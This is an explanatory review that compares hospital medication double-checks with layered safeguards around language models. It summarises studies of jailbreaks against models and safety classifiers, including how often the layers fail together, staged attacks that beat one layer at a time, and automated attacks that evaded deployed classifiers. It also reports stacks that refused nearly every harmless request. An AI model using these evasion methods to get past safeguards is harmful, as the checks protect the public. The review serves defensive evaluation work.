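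The required checks had no measurable benefit. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without a complete one. Errors included every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing, so most may not have been dangerous. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the results were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. These results can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly ever did one.

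Double-checking seemed to help more when it was optional. Nurses chose to do it for 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and these had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. A nurse who asks for help because something seems doubtful may pay more attention to the answer. But nurses may also have checked more at quieter times, when they would have made fewer mistakes anyway. The observers did find that nurses checked more often when they weren't doing two things at once.

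Stacked checks often add much less protection than one would expect from their number. Hospital evidence points to four main causes. Both checkers may rely on the same wrong information, or each may be less careful because the other exists. One decision by a manager or designer may weaken both checks. People may also learn to ignore a working check after too many false alarms.

### The same wrong information

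A double-check is weak when the first nurse primes the second, because the second tends to see what the first has described. In the simulation trial, nurses found both planted mistakes more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although a double-check could still have stopped them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the step that contained the mistake but didn't notice it.

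Two people who check separately can still miss the same error if they rely on the same source. If a doctor writes down the wrong dose, two careful nurses can each compare the syringe with the prescription and find that they match. Koyama and colleagues also doubted whether checks on a real ward can ever be fully independent, since the second nurse knows whose work it is and may trust that person too much.

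A bar-code scanner should solve part of this problem because it compares a code on the medicine with a code on the patient's wristband, so it doesn't rely on what the nurse believes. In one study of 12 rural American hospitals, 4 of 12 errors reached patients when nurses used bar codes, compared with 9 of 10 when they used double-checks. Koyama and colleagues rated this study as poor, and the error counts are tiny, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from a check with its own source of information.

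Staff can undo that advantage by working around the scanner, even while it is switched on. A 2008 study of bar-code systems by Ross Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround. The study combined direct observation, interviews and records of overridden alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (2011). *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes some staff attaching copies of patients' bar codes to computer carts and some carrying medicines that they had already scanned for several patients.

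A nurse who scans a patient's code from a cart can be at the wrong bed and still get a match. The computer records a successful check, but it has compared the medicine with the patient the nurse had in mind. The scan and the nurse's own check both depend on the nurse's belief about who is in the bed, and managers can't tell this from the record.

### Each check as a reason to relax

Two people who share responsibility for a check may each do it less thoroughly. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this among the main doubts about double-checking. Staff may also defer to a senior colleague, as researchers observed in the simulation trial. Ms. Morris's nurse similarly left the patient's objection for the laboratory to deal with.

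This kind of failure doesn't require any correlation between the checks. Suppose one nurse working alone misses 10% of mistakes. If two nurses relax so much that each misses 30%, and their failures are independent, they will miss

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

or 9% of mistakes. The hospital has doubled its effort and gained almost nothing. If each nurse misses 35%, the pair misses about 12% and is worse than one careful person. A developer or hospital that measures only the correlation between two checks would overlook this loss.

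The size of the effect is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from interviews and psychological theory, and people also skip checks for other reasons. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a recent review, identifies interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low as barriers. Only that belief resembles relaxing because somebody else will check, while the other barriers are closer to Reason's latent conditions.

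### One decision behind both failures

If a hospital has too few nurses, the person preparing a drug is more likely to make a mistake, and the person checking the drug has less time to catch the mistake. Chassin and Becher identified similar pressures in the Morris case. Hospitals were reducing their staff, shortening patients' stays and dividing care among more specialists. Each change made it less likely that anyone nearby knew the patient and could recognise something was wrong.

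New safety equipment can have the same effect. The Sydney hospital was introducing an electronic system for managing medicines, and the wider research was partly meant to find out whether it reduced errors. When nurses used the system, the odds of their doing a required double-check were 28% lower than with paper charts. The researchers suggested that this was because both nurses had to log in to a computer. A hospital that counted the electronic system and the second nurse as two separate layers would have missed that the first was weakening the second.

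Koppel and colleagues traced the bar-code workarounds to 31 causes. Some medicines had no bar code or had one that the scanner couldn't read, and some procedures required a nurse to wake a patient to scan a wristband. The hospital would do better to fix the labels and make the official procedure easier than the workaround, because another nurse with the same equipment will soon have the same reason to use it. A manager who sees only the workaround may blame the nurse instead. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interview studies, also found that a poor fit with clinical work could easily undermine the benefits of scanning.

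### When people learn to ignore a warning

Reason included untrustworthy alarms among the lasting weaknesses that designers can build into a system. *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that Koppel's group studied nearly 308,000 doses in five hospitals and found that nurses overrode barcode alerts for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. Many overrides may have been correct, since an unreadable label on the right medicine sets off a false alarm.

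The problem is that false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose one dose in 1,000 is for the wrong patient, and a scanner gives an alert for every such dose but also for 10% of correct ones. In 100,000 doses, there will be 100 real alerts and 9,990 false ones. A nurse who has seen about 100 false alerts for every real one has good reason to expect that the next will be false too. If the scanner detects a share $d$ of errors, and nurses override a share $o$ of the alerts without investigating, then

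$$P(\text{error stopped}) = d\,(1-o)$$

If a scanner detects every error but nurses override 95% of its alerts, it stops 5% of errors. A scanner that detects only 80% of errors, but raises so few false alarms that nurses override 20% of its alerts, stops 64%. Nurses don't override alerts at random, so the real difference would probably be smaller. The same tradeoff applies to prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations but usually lets them prescribe anyway.

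The culture of low expectations in the Morris case is a version of this problem that doesn't involve machines. A missing consent form is a warning sign, but staff who often see forms missing for harmless reasons will stop treating it as one. On most mornings they would have been right. But this habit also made several warnings useless at once, because staff had learned to explain them all the same way.

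### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Nearly all this research concerns people who wanted the checks to work. Reason's classification of unsafe acts includes sabotage, but the remedies deal mainly with honest mistakes. Ms. Morris acted as one of the checks by objecting from the beginning, whereas the user in a jailbreak is trying to get a harmful answer past the safeguards.

A weakness in a language model or a classifier usually remains until the developer fixes it, so an attacker who finds a request that gets past both layers can reuse that request. The Swiss cheese model is especially misleading on this point, because its holes open and close, and an accident depends on several of them lining up for a moment.

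Classifiers also lack some of the human weaknesses that cause errors in hospitals. A classifier doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or defer to a senior colleague, and a thousand false alarms don't make it less likely to flag the next request. Adding another layer doesn't change how it scores a request, though it can make the people who set its threshold less careful. The results on distraction and deference are therefore poor evidence about how a classifier will perform.

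This consistency is also a disadvantage, because every copy of a classifier has the same faults and running a second copy adds no protection. A nurse who misses a mistake on Monday, by contrast, might notice it on Tuesday, and a different nurse might notice it at once. People can also use information that no designer thought to include, whereas a classifier has only the text or activations that its developer gives it. Reason regarded people's ability to adjust in this way as one of a system's most important safeguards, and in the Morris case the rescue began when a radiologist wondered why a room was empty.

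The comparison with medicine is strongest for latent conditions, because in both fields people make the decisions about design, staffing and budgets. AI developers can test whether their checks fail together more easily than hospitals can. They can send the same harmful request through each layer separately and repeat the test thousands of times without putting a patient at risk.

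## Do the layers fail on the same requests?

Few researchers have run this kind of test on language models. The most careful attempt so far is an August 2026 study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, who attacked seven safeguards around two openly available models. They pointed out that two layers can fail on the same requests in three different senses, and that a developer can't work out the other two by measuring one.

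### Three ways to fail together

Suppose an attacker has ten harmful goals. The attacker targets only the model's refusals and finds prompts that work for goals 1 to 6. A separate attack on the classifier works for goals 4 to 9. Both attacks work for goals 4, 5 and 6, so the goal overlap is three out of ten.

Two layers can fail on the same goal without any single prompt getting past both. For goal 4, the prompt that overcame the refusal may be an elaborate story that the classifier flags, while the prompt that the classifier missed may be a mild rewording that the model declines. To measure the prompt overlap, a tester has to send all 12 successful prompts through both layers, and the overlap could be zero even with three goals in common. The formula for joint failure describes prompt overlap because it assumes that both layers receive the same input.

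The stack failure rate is the share of goals that an attacker achieves with both layers running together. A prompt overlap of zero doesn't guarantee a low rate, because the attacker can keep trying new prompts and might eventually find one for goal 4 that gets past both layers. Layers can also affect each other once a developer connects them. For instance, if one layer rewrites the prompt, the next layer receives text that it wasn't tested on.

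Goal overlap and the stack failure rate also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to GPT-3.5. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 46 of them within five attempts and to 67 within 80 attempts. Luo and Han also tested combinations of 15 defences and found that no single defence was best everywhere, but some combinations worked well. They measured how often each combination failed as a whole, so their results don't show whether its layers caught different prompts.

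### Seven safeguards around a weak model

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main target was Vicuna-7B, a small, old model that refuses relatively little. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Two of their safeguards are filters that look for statistically odd text, and two are probes that read different layers of the model's network. The refusal-priming prompt is an added instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. The perturbation aggregator sends the model several altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer typical of the majority. The last is a guard classifier, a separate language model that checks both the request and the answer.

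Each safeguard was attacked separately, three times. The first attack was an automated search that recombined sentences from a fixed pool. In the second, another language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The second attack used far fewer candidate prompts, with a median of 24 per goal compared with 720 for the first.

| Safeguard added to Vicuna | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Shared prompts blocked, of 800 | Harmless requests refused |
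|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 0 | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0 | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 7 | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 0 | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 30 | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 0 | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 0 | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 786 | 26% |

The top row shows what Vicuna's own training achieves. Against the first attack, only the guard classifier and, slightly, the aggregator improved on that result. Some of the other defenses work against cruder attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a certain kind of machine-generated gibberish, but none of the fluent ones. The middle-layer probe caught 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording, but none after the search had reworded them.

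### The control with no safeguard

The first attack tended to achieve the same goals against different safeguards. Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the correlations between safeguards' failures with a control, in which they ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard. The average correlation between the control runs was 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards scored higher, but the highest did so by only 0.026, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. So no pair of safeguards clearly failed together more than two runs of the attack on the unprotected model did.

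The average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards was 0.585, far from the near-zero value expected if they failed independently. Most of this correlation arises because Vicuna complies more readily with some goals than with others. When the researchers adjusted for how often the bare model complied with each goal, the average fell to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method attributed 83% of the correlation to differences in difficulty between goals. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern for programs, and without the adjustment, researchers could easily have mistaken it for a flaw that particular safeguards share.

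Pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. The classifier blocked almost everything, so its results varied too little for these correlations to be a good measure of how different it is.

An earlier version of the work shows how easily such a study can go wrong. That version, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 and concluded that independence failed for every measurable pair, but it had no repeated runs to compare these figures with. Alotaibi and Ahmed also disclose that separate searches in an earlier version had used the same random numbers. As a result, if neither of two safeguards blocked anything, the search against one repeated the search against the other.

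### The same prompt through every layer

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all their searches and sent each one through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe failed on exactly the same prompts, a correlation of 1. But neither had blocked any prompts, so two disabled filters would have had the same correlation. Four of the seven safeguards passed on Vicuna's own answer to nearly every prompt. Testers can detect this only if they also score the model without safeguards on the same prompts, which Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend for any such study.

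The guard classifier, by contrast, was close to an ideal second layer, at least against this attack. Vicuna alone gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the 800 prompts, and adding the classifier reduced this to 1.4%. The classifier therefore missed about 2% of the prompts on which the model's own training had failed.

The second attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard classifier, despite having about one-thirtieth of the first attack's budget. It succeeded 22% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguard, so on these figures the classifier added almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that the classifier was still useful because 81% of attempts failed. They explain that the first attack produced prompts that looked like jailbreaks, which the classifier recognised, while the second reworded the request until it looked harmless.

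The refusal-priming prompt showed the reverse pattern. It made no difference to the first attack but cut the success of the second from 22% to 7%. The prompt works by strengthening the model's own refusals, so refusal held up better against the attack that got past the classifier. This is encouraging evidence that each kind of layer can stop attacks the other misses, but it is weak. Each figure comes from a separate search, and the second attack might have overcome the priming prompt with a larger budget. The researchers didn't attack a combination of just these two safeguards.

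### What changed when the layers ran together

With all seven safeguards running, the first attack succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% against the guard classifier alone. That difference is too small to mean anything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the classifier and attacked the other six safeguards together. The attack succeeded 57% of the time. The rate expected from the separate tests was 47%, the share of goals on which all six had failed individually. The best of the six had let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five helped modestly. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

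They attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers. A simpler explanation may account for much of it. Each search involves luck, so even two runs against the bare model don't succeed on exactly the same goals. Each run succeeds on 74%, and the runs correlate at 0.62, so the share on which both succeed should be about

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

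Counting only the goals that two runs share thus lowers the apparent success rate by 7 percentage points when there is no safeguard to interact with. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. With six separate searches, there are more chances for one to miss a goal by bad luck. Whatever the cause, a developer who combines separate tests in this way will think the stack is safer than it is.

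The evidence that the layers interact is much stronger for harmless requests, because those tests involved no random search. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator then takes a vote over altered copies of a prompt that the model is already inclined to refuse. On a larger set of harmless requests that sound risky, the stack refused 398 of 400, which makes it useless, and most of its layers had hardly slowed the first attack.

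### A model that refuses more readily

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study with the chat version of Llama 2, which is much more likely to refuse. The first attack succeeded on about 15% of goals instead of 74%. This comparison is the study's only evidence about trained dispositions, and it is indirect because they never varied the refusal training by itself.

Most of the measurements were unreliable. The three control comparisons gave correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which vary too much to serve as a baseline. The full stack let nothing through in 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request, half of which Llama 2 refused on its own. Difficulty explained 34% of the correlation between safeguards, about half the share it explained with Vicuna. Developers most want to understand strong systems, but this method is least informative about those, because it can measure joint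 failure only when the layers fail fairly often.

The number of prompts a second layer blocks is a poor guide to how much it adds to the model's own refusals. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts sent to Llama 2, but the harmful answers that got through were almost the same as with no probe (a correlation of 0.965), because it mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but stopped more prompts that would have worked.

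Both models have about 7 billion weights and are several years old, and the study included only one guard classifier, so its percentages may not carry over to current systems. The automatic grader was also inconsistent, changing its verdict on whether an answer was harmful 4.7% of the time when it judged the same answer twice. One of the researchers reviewed 80 answers that the grader had judged consistently and agreed with it on 63. Errors of this size can't explain a fall from 74% to 3%, but they could easily hide or create small differences between the weaker safeguards. The main finding about the control held when the researchers used the human verdicts instead.

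### Do classifiers catch what the model answers?

Karne published a more direct test in September 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne sent the same 647 harmful requests to Google's Gemma 4, a current open model with 31 billion weights, and to seven monitors. Four of the monitors were classifiers that read the request, and the other three read Gemma's activations. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

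Each request had three versions, worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. Karne counted a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once in eight tries. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in direct or indirect form, and two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of these.

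Karne reports how often each monitor flagged the requests that Gemma refused and those it answered. These figures are enough to calculate the joint failure rate and the correlation between the two layers. The table gives both for the indirect requests.

| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | Both layers failed | Expected if independent | Correlation of failures |
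|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 24% | 22% | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 28% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 39% | 32% | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 50% | 45% | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 66% | 24% | 40% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe (activations) | 67% | 21% | 42% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe (activations) | 71% | 22% | 41% | 29% | 0.49 |

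Every monitor was weaker on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused, and a monitor could only have helped on the ones Gemma answered. The overlap varied a great deal between monitors. gpt-oss-safeguard, a large model that reasons from a written policy, failed almost independently of Gemma. All three monitors that read Gemma's activations overlapped with its refusals more than any text classifier did. They also flagged more of the requests that Gemma refused than any text classifier did, so a test that ignored Gemma's own behaviour would have made them look better than they were.

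These correlations cover indirect requests only. If we pool all three wordings, the correlation for Qwen3Guard rises from 0.30 to 0.51, because blunt requests were easy for both layers and indirect ones were hard for both. The lower figure is more relevant when somebody has already found the wording that works.

Adding more monitors barely helped. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The best single monitor let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. The best pair let through 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary conversations. When Karne allowed the single monitor to flag the same share, it let through only 116. When Karne combined all seven monitors and limited them to flagging 1% of ordinary conversations in total, they let through 184, more than the best one alone.

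The results were similar with a second model, Qwen3-32B, except that gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused and answered requests about equally often. This is good evidence that the layers' failures overlap in current models even without a deliberate attack. But all four classifiers read only the request. An indirect request can lead to an answer that is explicit about the harm, and an output classifier might catch that answer. Karne's study did not test this.

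*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) made a similar comparison with 15 open models, using 1,712 harmful prompts that other researchers had reworded, wrapped in persuasive arguments or turned into jailbreaks. The typical model refused 32% of them, along with 4.5% of harmless prompts. With its threshold set to flag the same share of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.5% of the harmful prompts overall but only 19% of those the model had answered. Together the two layers would stop roughly 45% of the harmful prompts, compared with 59% if their failures were independent.

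The overlap is probably less serious than this suggests. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and counted every other reply as an answer. Of the 135 such answers they checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in unusual words. Many of the prompts that both layers seemed to miss therefore produced no harmful help. Karne's figures are more reliable on this point because a language model judged each of Gemma's replies and human readers checked the judgments.

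Mishra and colleagues also looked at why probes overlap with refusals. Earlier work had raised the hope that a probe could detect a model's recognition of harm even when the refusal was suppressed. To test this, they picked prompts that one model refused and another answered. A probe's score should be about the same in both models if it responds to the request itself, but higher in the model that refuses if it picks up each model's decision.

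The result depended on where the probe read the activations. When Latent Guard read them at the end of the user's request, it was largely unaffected by the model's decision whether to refuse, but it caught only 23% of harmful prompts, fewer than the model's refusals did. When it read them just before the reply began, it caught 44%, but its score followed that decision. Of the 38 monitors tested, those that clearly beat the model's refusals also tracked them closely. A developer choosing among these probes would have to give up some accuracy to get a check that is fairly separate from the refusals.

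### Which layer stopped the request?

Developers often publish a single safety figure for a model and its classifier together. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed that readers can learn little about either layer from such a figure. They used WildGuard to screen prompts for two models that accept both text and images, and counted separately how many prompts the classifier blocked and how many of the rest each model refused.

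When the harmful requests were in coded form, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the researchers gave it the plain request behind the code, it blocked 98, and its share rose to 99%. No real classifier receives that plain request, but Zhang and colleagues found that some published test software supplies it by default. The classifier can't read images, so when the requests were pictures of text, it blocked none and every refusal came from the models.

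In the picture test, the text classifier failed on every request, so the outcome depended entirely on the model's training. Without any classifier, Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to only 6% of the pictured requests, while Pixtral gave harmful answers to 60%. Adding either of two text classifiers to Pixtral left its rate about the same, but a classifier that could read images reduced it to 2%. The text classifiers missed the pictured requests in both systems, but both layers failed together mainly in the system with Pixtral, the weaker model.

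These counts show which layer acted but not how much the layers overlap, because nobody knows whether the model would also have refused the prompts the classifier blocked.

### Does a different kind of check help more?

If similar layers fail together, it should help to combine layers that work in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on checks that review an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One check was a set of 174 hand-written rules that search the action's text for patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran every check on 560 actions it was supposed to block.

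Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if the two had failed independently.

Yang expressed such results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

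Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, this gives $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so the second judge counted as about a third of an independent layer. Pairs of judges scored about 1.2 to 1.4 in the stricter of Yang's two analyses, and the rules combined with one judge scored about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference, as an OpenAI judge paired with a DeepSeek judge scored 1.26.

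This supports the idea that the kind of mechanism matters more than who developed it, and it is a reason for caution about systems in which one language model guards another. But Yang assumed that the agent had already gone wrong and tested only the checks around it, so the result doesn't measure a trained disposition. Yang also didn't adapt the actions to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

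Yang's data were consistent with the rules and the judges failing independently, but were too sparse to establish it. On a set of risky code from another team, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of the rules and judges overlapped considerably more. Yang also could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from difficult cases. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

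Some of the conclusions depended on how Yang counted uncertain verdicts. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches, which makes it look like the best of the group, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses. The right choice depends on whether a person is there to review the actions, and Yang's experiment had no reviewer.

However, a layer isn't useful just because it differs from the others. The rules missed 53% of 87 actions involving cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth. But when Yang put the improved rules behind groups of three judges, the new rules caught no additional actions, because the judges had already caught every action those rules could catch.

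## What do attacks on whole systems show about joint failure?

Overlap measurements describe what happens when a single prompt is tested against both layers. But an attacker can send thousands of prompts and learn from each failure, which can make the two layers fail together even if they share no weakness.

### Searching one layer at a time

Suppose that each of two layers yields to one attempt in 1,000, and that their failures are independent. An attacker who can only try at random gets past both once in a million attempts. Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep whatever beat one layer while working on the other. Each search then takes about 1,000 attempts, or 2,000 in total. For layers that yield with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the average numbers of attempts are

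$$N_{\text{together}} = \frac{1}{p_1p_2} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{separately}} = \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2}$$

An attacker who can tell when each layer has been beaten can work on the layers one at a time. Similarly, a padlock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Extra layers add little against such an attacker. If each layer takes 1,000 tries to beat, adding a third layer to two raises the total from 2,000 to 3,000, whereas an attacker who had to beat all the layers at once would go from a million tries to a billion.

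Both layers can therefore fail together without sharing a weakness. If the same two layers' failures had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about one random attempt in 2,000. So independent layers that an attacker can search separately are about as easy to beat as strongly correlated layers that the attacker must beat at the same time.

The argument depends on the attacker knowing which layer blocked each attempt, and on the two solutions working in combination. They may do so only some of the time, because text that gets past a classifier can also confuse the model. If one combination in ten works, and the attacker repeats both searches after every failure, the total is about 20,000 attempts, which is still a fiftieth of a million. More attempts also raise the attacker's chance of getting caught, since every blocked request gives the developer a reason to look at the account.

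### A pipeline built to be attacked

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tried this on their own system in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*. The team was mainly from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, and the government's UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They placed one filter before and one after Qwen3-14B, an open model with some refusal training. The best filter they found was Google's general-purpose model Gemma 2 with a few examples in its instructions. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a version of Gemma 2 that Google had fine-tuned to detect harmful content.

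Three conventional attacks never succeeded against this pipeline on a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose. A staged attack that targeted the layers one after another then succeeded on 71% of the requests. A developer who tested only the first three attacks would have concluded that the layers worked almost perfectly.

The full paper, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), gives some reasons for caution about the 71%. That figure comes from the most successful of the four versions of the staged attack that the researchers ran to the end. The attack had up to 40 tries at each request and relied on knowing which layer had blocked an attempt. On the other hand, only answers with the highest possible harm score counted as successes. The test also favoured the defence by letting the filters block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

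This is good evidence that testing with ordinary attacks can badly overstate the strength of a layered system. It is weaker evidence that layers can fail together without a shared weakness. Both filters were Gemma 2, so they probably shared some weaknesses, and the researchers didn't measure how much their failures overlapped. But the attack used a separate solution for each filter, so it didn't depend on a shared weakness.

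The filters made the attacker's work harder even after they had failed. Against Qwen3-14B with no filters, the staged attack did worse than the best conventional attack, because the parts aimed at the filters interfered with the part aimed at the model.

McKenzie and colleagues also developed a version of the attack on a different pipeline, and it succeeded 33% of the time when they moved it to this one. This suggests that hiding which layer blocked a request wouldn't stop every attack. However, they chose the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's separate parts, so the attacker in this test had some information about those parts. They also say that this version wouldn't work against classifiers that read an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's do.

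The pipeline was much smaller than a commercial one and had no exchange classifier. The researchers report that attacking component by component also exposed vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the approach isn't limited to small open models. But the 71% applies to their own pipeline and isn't an estimate for either product.

### What the strongest attack did to deployed classifiers

A jailbreak that gets past every layer is of little use if the model can no longer answer properly. Disguised requests caused this loss of ability in Claude Opus 4, and researchers call it the "jailbreak tax". It has looked like an extra safeguard that requires no work from the developer.

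Anthropic researchers tested whether this protection lasts as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional testers, and 19 of them disguised the request with some kind of code. The researchers gave each model five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared its accuracy with and without a jailbreak:

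$$\text{relative loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at maximum length. Without that extra reasoning, Opus 4.6's average loss was about 11% based on the published scores, similar to Opus 4.5's. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding disguised requests.

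Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. On questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, Opus 4.6 scored 97% normally and 73% under the average jailbreak, even with maximum reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also tested nine of the jailbreaks on longer biology tasks that an AI agent carries out in many steps. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, and it lost 40% of its score on average. They call this result preliminary because a better-adapted attack might lower the score less. Still, it suggests that jailbreaks hinder long projects more than single questions.

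The most worrying result comes from an automated attack that UK AISI developed. The researchers used it on 25 harmful biology prompts with each of the three models that Anthropic guarded with Constitutional Classifiers, and between 92% and 100% of the exchanges went unblocked. The attack reduced the models' accuracy on the benchmark questions by less than 5%, and by just 2% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The classifiers had performed much better in the bounty programmes.

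The researchers suspect that the attack misleads the classifier without changing the question the model has to answer. If so, getting past one layer hardly interferes with getting past the other. Attacks that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not do more damage to the model's answers, although the researchers had hoped they would. Interference gave the defender some extra protection in the small open pipeline but almost none here.

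Yet the study doesn't directly show both layers failing on the same request. The evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier didn't block, including any in which the model refused. The capability scores come from harmless benchmark questions, which the model has no reason to refuse. Suppose 24 of 25 exchanges went unblocked, but the model refused in 10 of those 24. The evasion rate would be 96%, but at most 14 of the 25 exchanges, or 56%, would have given the user a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues didn't publish the number of refusals, so joint failure is partly an inference.

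This inference is reasonable because other testers have observed the harmful answers themselves. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. The institute's later article, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, again reports success against every model tested. So the refusals and classifiers of commercial systems do fail together when experts attack them, although these reports don't give a failure rate for each layer.

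### What an attacker without special skills can buy

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests whole systems against a less capable attacker. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. There were 72 harmful requests in each threat category: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one category.

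| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, adds that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok's cyber category alone would cost an attacker $24. The two previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Grading errors are far too small to explain the difference between the companies. In a sample that people checked, the automatic graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

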